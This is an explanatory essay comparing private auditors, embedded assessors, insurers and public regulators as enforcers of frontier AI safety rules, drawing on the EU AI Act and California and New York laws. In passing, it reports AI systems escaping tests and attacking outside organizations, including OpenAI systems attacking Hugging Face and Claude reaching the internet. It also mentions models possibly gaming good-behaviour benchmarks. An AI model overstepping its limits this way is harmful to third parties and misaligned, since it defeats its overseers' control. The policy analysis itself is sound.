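# Private monitors or public regulators as the main enforcers of AI safety rules

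## What enforcing an AI safety rule involves

Enforcing an AI safety rule means finding out whether developers obey it, judging the evidence, and imposing a consequence on those who do not. The rules mainly apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Public regulators and private monitors can both do this work. A public regulator is a state body with legal power to inspect, order and punish. A private monitor is any non-state body that checks a developer's compliance, such as an auditor, a licensed verifier, an insurer or a firm that sells monitoring software.

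Until recently, developers mostly checked themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that at the end of 2025 outsiders assessed only the companies that volunteered, and depended on those companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Pressure for firmer oversight grew in 2026, after autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic then promised outside evaluators much closer access, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

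### One rule, five jobs

A safety rule might require that, before releasing a model, a developer test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Nobody can enforce this rule until someone sets a standard by deciding which capabilities count, which tests are acceptable, how hard testers must try and what result is too dangerous. A legislature or an agency can write the standard, and so can industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, already publishes guidance on what outside assessments are for.

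Whoever writes an AI safety standard has to rely on shaky science. Writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and when a model scores well on a benchmark of good behavior, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark. Evaluators have more practice testing capabilities, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organization, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that even there it is "notoriously difficult" to build a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants. A poor standard also wastes the effort of everyone who later applies it. A 2021 New York City law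 requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do, according to the center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

The next step is to gather evidence. Someone has to run the tests or watch the developer run them, and also find any models that nobody tested. Governments have done some of this work. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Private evaluators have done more, though most had only the access of an ordinary user.

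The timing of tests matters as much as access. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In Apollo's view, some of the gravest risks come from models that a company is still using only in-house. Apollo was preparing to offer itself as the remedy, but the argument does not depend on that. If the rule requires tests "before release" and the harm happens months earlier, a more diligent inspector will not help, and the rule itself has to change.

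Someone must then judge the evidence, and competent people can disagree about it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including risks from AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that part with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could only publish this doubt. If a legal duty had depended on that threshold, whether Anthropic had broken the law would have depended on who made the final decision, which could be a court, an agency or a licensed verifier.

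When a developer breaks a rule, the state can fine it, issue orders or block a release. Private bodies rely on contracts and publicity, so they can refuse a certificate, cancel an insurance policy or publish an embarrassing finding. Refusing a certificate is a weak penalty unless customers or the law require one.

Someone also has to oversee the enforcers. In September 2026 several large developers signed an accord with the White House and promised to bring in independent auditors or evaluators. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs an audit firm that would profit from stricter entry rules, but some body has to decide who counts as an auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled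 on the board that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. It would write standards subject to government approval and could strip a bad auditor of its accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Public regulators need oversight too, usually from the courts and the legislature.

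Five enforcement jobs can be divided between private and public bodies in 32 ways, or more if the two share a job. Choosing between private and public enforcement therefore means making a choice for each job, and current laws and bills make these choices differently. Brundage and colleagues favor a mixture borrowed from financial auditing, in which private auditors examine the companies while government sets minimum requirements, supervises the auditors and punishes negligent audits.

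### When a developer complies

All of this is meant to change what a developer does, and there is a simple condition for when it will. In the standard economic model, which Polinsky and Shavell (2005) set out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a party breaks a rule only if the gain from doing so exceeds the expected fine. Write g for the gain, f for the fine and p for the probability that the violator is caught and has to pay. The developer complies when

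p × f > g.

Suppose a developer gains $30 million by skipping the dangerous-capability tests, because it saves their cost and releases its model some weeks early, and the fine for skipping them is $50 million. The chance of detection has to be above 60 percent (30 divided by 50) for the expected fine to exceed the gain. At 50 percent, the expected fine is only $25 million, so the developer gains $5 million on average by cheating. If inspectors catch just one violator in five, the fine has to exceed $150 million to outweigh the gain.

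A p of 60 percent is harder to reach than it may sound, because p is the product of the success rates at several of the jobs above. Suppose evidence-gathering turns up 90 percent of violations, whoever judges the evidence recognizes 80 percent of those, and a penalty follows in 80 percent of the remaining cases. Each rate would be respectable for a real agency, but multiplied together they give a p of about 58 percent, which is too low to keep the developer from skipping the tests.

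The condition determines whether a given fine deters, but not how large the fine should be. Polinsky and Shavell set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation does $2 billion of damage and the enforcer catches one violator in four, the fine should be $8 billion. This formula fails when the violator does not have the money. A firm that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes is "judgment-proof", and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Better detection can make up some of the shortfall, but even certain detection is not enough for a catastrophe that costs more than everything the company owns.

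Executives who dislike risk or fear a scandal are easier to deter than the arithmetic implies. A company that believes it is in a race may be harder to deter, because it may value a few weeks' lead at far more than the sales those weeks would bring.

### Where incentives go wrong

Even without a regulator, a developer would do some testing, because it would lose customers if its model harmed them. It has much less reason to protect everyone else. Economists call harm to people who took no part in the activity that caused it an externality, as when a factory dumps its waste to save the cost of hauling it away. The attack on Hugging Face is an AI example, because OpenAI built and ran the systems but another company had to deal with the intrusion. Hiring a private monitor does not by itself solve this problem, since the monitor's customer is the developer and the likely victims are not party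 to the contract.

An enforcer can also drift toward the interests of the firms it oversees, which is called capture. This can happen without bribes, for example when an official hopes for a job at an AI company or an evaluator shares offices and friends with the people under evaluation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Such ties make capture easier but don't prove it, and METR published its doubt about Anthropic's warning threshold two months later.

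A scheme is incentive-compatible if each party does best for itself by doing what the scheme intends. Many obvious designs for AI testing fail this condition. A developer that designs the test its model must pass before release gains from making the test weak. If the developer also picks the auditor, an auditor who wants repeat business gains from overlooking problems. One remedy is to have someone else assign the auditor and set the fee, so that the auditor earns nothing extra by being lenient.

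### The private monitors

Four kinds of private monitor come up again and again in the debate. An auditor examines a developer at intervals against a written standard. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with standing access inside the company. A continuous-monitoring vendor sells software that watches AI systems as they run, and an insurer agrees to pay for harm the developer causes in return for a premium. Their usual terms look roughly like this:

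| Monitor | Who pays | What it can see | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Usually the developer, by fee | Records, controls and test results within an agreed scope | A critical opinion, or no certificate |
| Embedded assessor | Often donors; the developer may cover costs | Internal models, transcripts and some staff, on terms the developer accepts | Publication, subject to redactions, and complaints to the board |
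| Continuous-monitoring vendor | The developer, or a business that uses its models | Live activity on the systems the customer connects | An alert, or a halt if the customer allows it |
| Insurer | The developer, by premium | Whatever the applicant discloses, plus any audit the insurer demands | A higher price, an exclusion, or no cover |

Embedded assessors are the newest of these in AI, and their terms vary widely. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic says evaluators should own none of its equity and should not depend on it financially. METR has other funding, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of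 about $71 million in six months.

OpenAI followed in November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but pays Transluce no fee. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and can publish the requests and any refusals. It may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Critics who spoke to NPR agreed, and complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards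 for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

An assessor that sees more evidence can't necessarily tell the public more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August risk report, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made, but readers have to take much of the rest on trust.

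None of these assessors can stop a release. The most Transluce can do is take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. In the deterrence condition, an embedded assessor raises p but leaves f to others.

The four also overlap. Apollo Research, which has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months under *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Auditors are moving toward continuous work too, because a finding about an AI system can become outdated within days or weeks. Desai describes a new service that combines a conventional security audit with a certificate for AI agents, with new tests every quarter. Insurers need audits to price the risk, but Brundage and colleagues note that some exclude AI-related harms altogether, which leaves those insurers with no reason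 to look for such harms.

### Three positions and four questions

Almost everyone in this debate would accept a mix of enforcers, but they disagree about which should have the main role. Some favor public regulators, arguing that only the state can force developers to give access and only the state is accountable to the people at risk. Others favor licensed private verifiers, often called independent verification organizations. Government would approve these verifiers and set the outcomes they must secure, and specialists who can keep pace with the technology would do the checking. A third group would rely on insurers. Developers would have to pay for the harm they cause and carry insurance against it, and insurers would insist on precautions because their own money would be at stake.

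The three camps disagree on four questions. Would private enforcers check and punish enough when much of the harm would fall on people outside the contract? Would they stay honest while the company they monitor pays them? Would public agencies do any better, given that they too can be captured and must keep up with a very fast industry? Should enforcement come before harm, through inspections and blocked releases, or afterward, through fines and damages? The answer on timing narrows the choice of enforcer, because an insurer can price an accident, but only someone with authority over the developer can hold back a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

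## The case for public regulators

Private monitors depend on the consent of the companies they examine. METR and Transluce see what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show them, and an insurer can examine only a company that wants insurance. A state agency can demand access without the developer's consent, fine a company that refuses, and forbid the release of a model that looks too dangerous. Supporters of public regulators consider these powers the core of enforcement and think a monitor without them can only give advice.

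### What the state can do that others cannot

Public regulators differ most clearly from private monitors in their power to compel access. If OpenAI turns down a request from Transluce, it risks only some bad publicity. In the European Union (EU), a developer that turns away the European Commission, the EU's executive body, risks a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows Commission officials to request a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, the machines that host it, and as much access as the company gives its own employees. They may also order the company to switch off any logging that would record what they do with the model, so that it can't read their test questions and train its next model to answer them.

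Some tests also produce material that nobody should publish. To learn whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to push it to try, and the transcript of a successful attempt may be part of a recipe. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) also worry that test results could leak into the training data of later models, and they suggest requiring security clearances for the most intrusive tests. A private firm can employ people with clearances, but the government decides who gets one, and a good test may require the government's classified knowledge about weapons.

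Blocking a release also requires legal authority. A developer can release a model without a certificate or an insurance policy unless a law requires one, so a private scheme meant to stop dangerous releases still needs the state to enforce it.

Supporters also argue that enforcers should answer to the people at risk. People whom a model might harm have no contract with its developer or auditor, but they may have a vote. Voters in California and New York elect the attorneys general who enforce those states' AI safety laws, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission. This oversight is fairly loose, since few people choose an attorney general for their views on AI, and a French company harmed by an American model has no vote in California. But it is still more than the people at risk get from a contract between a developer and its auditor. A theorem in the economics of law enforcement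 also favors public enforcers where harms are very large.

An agency with a public budget does not have to rely on the companies it investigates for resources. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR spent them on a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. The credits may not have softened METR's findings, but an investigator who depends on the company under investigation has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

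Public agencies often take industry money too. New York's new AI office will charge developers fees to fund its oversight, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, and Stein and colleagues themselves recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. The important difference is that a developer can drop an auditor it finds too strict, but cannot escape a strict agency by paying its levy to a more lenient one.

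### Evidence from nine high-risk industries

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in industries other than AI to see when public bodies do the auditing themselves. Eight are American: airworthiness certification for civil aircraft, approval of medical software, authorization of radio devices, audits of companies' annual reports, monitoring of risk in financial securities, and separate cybersecurity regimes for nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

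They divided each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each part. This could be a public body, an auditor that the public body appoints, an auditor that the company picks, or the company itself. They then rated each industry low, medium or high on conditions that might explain the differences, using some rather crude proxies:

- **Harm to outsiders:** ratings in national risk registers.
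- **Uncertainty about the risk:** the length of the relevant technical standards, and the share of them still under development.
- **Cost of verification:** how invasive the test procedure is.
- **Sensitivity of the information:** the government's secrecy classifications.
- **Market concentration:** the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares.

They also rated how rare the auditors' skills are, based on salaries, and how much the public cares, based on the number of Google News results.

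Stein and colleagues call the first four conditions together "criticality". Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. In aviation, they take a large part in developing the tests and in collecting and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the agency checks the auditors. A faulty radio does relatively little harm, and there are far too many kinds for one agency to test. Concentration matters because an agency can examine a handful of aircraft makers closely but not thousands of small firms.

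Stein and colleagues used this pattern to derive a three-step procedure for assigning AI audits. The first step is to assess criticality. A developer should pick its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardized. The second is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. A large volume of audits that need no sensitive information favors private firms. The third is to match the audit with the type of auditor whose strengths it requires.

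A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. A serious test may need access to the model's internals, the results are sensitive, there is no agreed standard method, and a mistake could hurt many outsiders. Only a few companies build such models, so the number of tests is manageable. The procedure therefore gives this job to a public body or to experts it appoints. If the same rule also requires the developer to keep records and name someone responsible for the tests, a private firm can check those requirements, since auditors have checked similar ones in other industries for decades.

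Stein and colleagues therefore propose dividing AI oversight between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies should participate directly in tests that concern critical risks such as national security, expose sensitive information, and require full or partial access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle audits of a company's governance, most security audits, and benchmark tests based only on a model's answers. Government would accredit these auditors, set quality standards for them, and penalize those that fail to meet them.

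Stein and colleagues estimate that the public share of the work would still require hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU, if AI remains both critical and concentrated. They counted auditors at American agencies and scaled the numbers to the American AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion. The roughly 1,800 auditors in aviation scaled to 600 to 900 for AI, and the 1,200 in medical devices scaled to 100 to 200. The 40 in nuclear cybersecurity scaled to 1,250 to 2,000, a result that reflects the scaling method more than AI's needs. Stein and colleagues call these figures rough and acknowledge that an industry's need for audits may not be proportional to its size.

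A simpler calculation gives a similar number. The original estimate assumes that up to a dozen auditors may have to work on a single threat. With six frontier developers and five kinds of threat, a separate team of twelve for each combination comes to 360 people. Sharing teams across companies could reduce that number, but "hundreds" seems about right.

The study is much weaker evidence on whether public auditing works. Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each industry, and they say they do not measure how effective the audits are. Following earlier theory, they assume that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions. Aviation would appear in the same place on their chart even if its regulators had done a terrible job. They also acknowledge that politics and history shape these regimes, so public involvement in dangerous industries may partly reflect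 voter demand.

The ratings also do not settle where AI belongs. On a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all the conditions, nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio devices score 1.43. Stein and colleagues give advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86, from slightly above financial securities to above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks AI risks are modest could accept the framework and still leave most of the checking to private firms. In 2026, AI systems under test broke into other companies' systems, which counts against the view that the risks are modest but does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

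### The European Commission's powers

The EU now has a public regulator with most of the powers that supporters want. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

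The AI Office may evaluate a model when a company's documents do not settle whether it complies, or when it needs to investigate risks on a European scale. *Article 92* of the Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on its behalf. If the Commission finds a problem, it may request remedies, and *Article 93* allows it to ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101*, a company that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

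For a developer with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, since that exceeds €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it stood to gain €30 million by skipping its safety tests, a more than 5 percent chance of paying the maximum would outweigh the gain. Actual fines may be far lower. The Commission must keep them proportionate to the violation, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

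The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market temporarily, before any formal case begins, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. Developers do not have to wait for approval before release, as they would under a licensing system, so officials must notice the danger and step in.

In a note on its new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its "first tool of choice" and says they will continue, with formal powers in reserve for cases where dialogue is not enough. Most of the leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter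 on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. The members serve renewable two-year terms, advise on how to evaluate models, and can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous one. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission. The panel provides some of the expertise that governments are said to lack, but it draws on the same small pool of experts as the private monitors. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, is a founder of Apollo Research, which has a team inside OpenAI. Before appointing an expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, so someone from Apollo would be an awkward choice to evaluate OpenAI.

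The attacks of summer 2026 gave the Commission its first big case, though OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came to light shortly before its powers took effect. Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

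It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these attacks, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested avoiding the problem by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission may have the power to inspect a model, including its weights, but no violation to punish.

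The Act's timetable leaves another gap. Full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A recent package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, also postpones the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. That delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

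### California and New York

The two leading American state laws are much weaker. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), mainly requires openness. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

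| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney General, with some provisions left to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

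The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists what California can penalize: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking one's own safety framework. A $1 million fine may be enough to enforce the paperwork requirements, because publishing a document costs little and a developer gains little by hiding it. But if a developer would gain $30 million by skipping tests it promised in its framework, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. The risk of a scandal might deter it, or a court might count many separate violations, which would raise the total fine.

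Legislators chose these limits. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. They also took risk assessments of models that companies use internally out of public view, so the state's emergency services office receives only confidential summaries. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits by independent third parties. Its penalties could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing costs for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that used $500 million of computing, a first violation could have led to a penalty of $50 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

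New York also weakened its bill. The bill originally set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki, and the final version drops the third-party audit in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates a permanent office that can write regulations, publish yearly reports on AI risks and require developers to register. California leaves the penalties to an attorney general who has many other laws to enforce, so New York's office may matter more than its fines.

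Neither state requires official approval before a release, so their laws are poor evidence of what a strong public regulator could achieve. They do suggest that legislatures may be unwilling to create one, which is a problem for anyone who wants public regulators as the main enforcers.

### Government institutes that test but cannot punish

Some governments have built technical expertise without the legal power to act on it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models by agreement with the developers. They have found problems before release, which shows that governments can hire people with the skills to do so. But neither body can fine a developer, delay a release or compel a developer to hand over a model.

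Stein and colleagues describe the tests by such institutes as one-off audits without continuous access, and say that shortages of staff, skill and access have held back public auditing of AI. They recommend that the institutes concentrate on the most critical audits, learn by carrying them out, review the work of private auditors, and share tools such as Inspect, the British institute's software for testing models. They also recommend that regulators guarantee access and consider linking the results to penalties.

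One reason to separate testing from enforcement is that a developer may speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine it. An institute that finds problems early also does some good even if no one is penalized. But this arrangement depends on the developer's goodwill, so it is likely to fail with the company that has the most to hide. The EU's AI Office combines both roles, with 38 people on its safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team, according to the Commission's count in July.

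### Speed and cost

Critics say that public enforcement is too slow and expensive for such a fast-moving industry, and that agencies may lack expertise or fall under the influence of the companies they oversee. The first months of enforcement in Europe give these critics some support. OpenAI disclosed its attack in July, the Commission asked for information in October, and in early December it was still reading the answers. Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company may then go to court.

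Supporters reply that much of this delay protects the accused company, and that an agency with the power to ruin a product launch should hear the company's case first. When speed matters more, the Commission can impose interim measures and hear the arguments later. It can also demand access by a fixed date and fine a company that misses it. A private monitor may start sooner if the developer cooperates, but has no remedy if the developer stalls.

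The small number of frontier developers helps keep the cost of public enforcement down. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that called for early use of the new powers, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget, which would bring the safety and compliance teams to 110. That is still fewer than the 160 that the research group Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare, and far fewer than Stein and colleagues had in mind.

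Even the staffing they estimate would cost little compared with the industry's revenue. Three hundred specialists at $250,000 each would cost $75 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the $25 billion in revenue on which Stein and colleagues based their figures. Private verifiers would have to hire from the same small group of experts, so giving them the work would not remove the cost. For sudden surges in work, Stein and colleagues suggest that agencies keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call in quickly.

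The cost might also fall with time. In aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardized guidelines, which eventually let private auditors take over some of the work. Starting with private auditors could make that learning harder, because companies and auditors do not always share what they know. As examples, Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the information that auditors withheld in the scandal at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

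The reply on cost is convincing, at least for the handful of frontier developers. The reply on speed depends on officials being willing to exercise powers they have barely used. They also face pressure from abroad. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". An order to keep an American company's newest model off the European market would probably provoke a stronger reaction, and the Commission would have to issue it on preliminary evidence.

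## The case for licensed private verifiers

The European Commission has the power to inspect a model, but it still needs a good test to run. Supporters of licensed private verifiers doubt that governments can invent such tests as fast as the technology changes, and they do not want developers to decide what counts as safe. They propose that licensed firms compete to design the best tests.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a detailed version of this idea, which they call regulatory markets. They first proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), when Clark was still at OpenAI. The idea therefore comes partly from the industry it would regulate, although it would constrain developers more than the laws of California or New York do.

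### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark (2026) begin *Regulatory Markets* with what they call the technical deficit of governments. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn demands for safe or unbiased AI into technical requirements quickly enough. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not specify how to measure risk or how much is acceptable.

Governments have mostly hoped that private standards bodies would fill in the details of AI rules. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standard for managing AI requires a company to adopt objectives such as "fairness", assess the impacts of its AI and keep records. The company still chooses what fairness means and how to measure it, so Hadfield and Clark think the standard does not reduce the technical deficit.

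Hadfield and Clark would object even to a precise ISO standard, because of who writes it. ISO's committees consist mainly of engineers, most of whom work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public usually has to pay to read the result. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards, and the license forbade them to share copies. They call this problem a democratic deficit. It did not matter much when engineers were agreeing on screw threads, or in 1836 on how to stop steamboat boilers from exploding, because everyone shared the goal. But people disagree about what makes an automated hiring decision fair, and they normally settle such disagreements through legislatures and courts.

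The democratic argument seems the stronger of the two. Hadfield and Clark themselves describe a government that wrote technical requirements quickly. After China regulated generative AI in 2023, its standards administration told developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, plus 500 that a model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first 500 and at most 5 percent of the second 500. Hadfield and Clark rightly point out that nobody knows how these rules affect the quality and cost of AI systems, but the same would be true of a private regulator's first attempt.

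Hadfield and Clark's deeper claim is that even if governments could hire the best engineers, public employees would lack the rewards and support they need to invent new methods of oversight: "This is just not what the public sector is good at." Their evidence is mostly about money. In 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the budget of America's National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. Private companies' larger budgets do not show that a well-funded agency would spend badly, and Britain's AI Security Institute has built testing software that outsiders use. But if the money is going to stay in the private sector, a law that creates paying customers for safety tests is one way to attract some of it to safety testing.

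### How a regulatory market works

The scheme has four steps:

1. **Government sets the outcomes.** An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. **Government licenses private regulators.** An applicant has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes. Several applicants get licenses in each field, so that they compete.
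3. **Developers must buy.** Each developer has to sign a contract with a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and it can switch.
4. **Government checks the regulators.** It measures their results, and it can attach conditions to a license, suspend it or revoke it.

A private regulator in this scheme does more than an ordinary auditor. It writes the detailed requirements, gathers and judges the evidence, and can fine its own clients if the government authorizes it to. The government decides what the rules should achieve and which regulators keep their licenses. Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on price and efficiency but not on leniency. Every licensed regulator has to achieve the same outcomes, so in theory a lax one would lose its license before it could win many clients.

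The proposal's main AI example concerns biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed "red team", a group that attacks a model to find out whether it can be made to do harm. A panel of experts would then license red teams under the general principle that their work must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot get a model to significantly help a terrorist make certain toxins. At first the panel would have to judge for itself what "high confidence" requires. It would re-examine the licensees often, and over time it could replace some of its judgments with written requirements or numerical scores.

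The same market could serve several countries even if they disagree on the rules. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the finished system, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Country A accepts all seven. Country B distrusts the panels, and Country C distrusts checks on training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries after one kind of test, even if each country sets its own passing score. This is an advantage over public agencies, whose authority usually ends at the border, so that a developer selling in Europe, California and New York already answers to three sets of officials.

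### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The fourth step works well when failures are common. A city with thousands of self-driving cars will soon have enough collisions to show which private regulator is doing a poor job. Catastrophes don't provide this kind of evidence, because everyone hopes there will never be one.

Suppose a government wants 95 percent confidence that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in 1,000 per year. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, so the government would need 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. If six developers each keep four models in use, they accumulate 24 model-years annually, and reaching 3,000 takes 125 years. A private regulator with a third of the market would need 375 years to show that the models it oversees meet the same standard.

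So the government cannot judge these regulators by the outcome it cares about. It can judge their methods, as the expert panel does in the biological weapons example. It can also send its own red team to attack models that a private regulator has passed, much as Hadfield and Clark suggest stress-testing the regulators of drones. If the team breaks a model that a licensee called secure, the government learns that the licensee missed a weakness without waiting for a disaster. But the government then needs some of the expertise that the scheme relies on private regulators to supply.

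The market also has to be large enough to support competition. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might limit each regulator's market share. If six frontier developers were split evenly among three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients, and losing one would halve its business. The regulators could also serve many smaller AI companies, but few of those would need the most demanding tests. Hadfield and Clark do not think their model suits every situation, and it is hard to start with frontier AI because there are so few firms and disasters are so rare.

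### Ball's voluntary version

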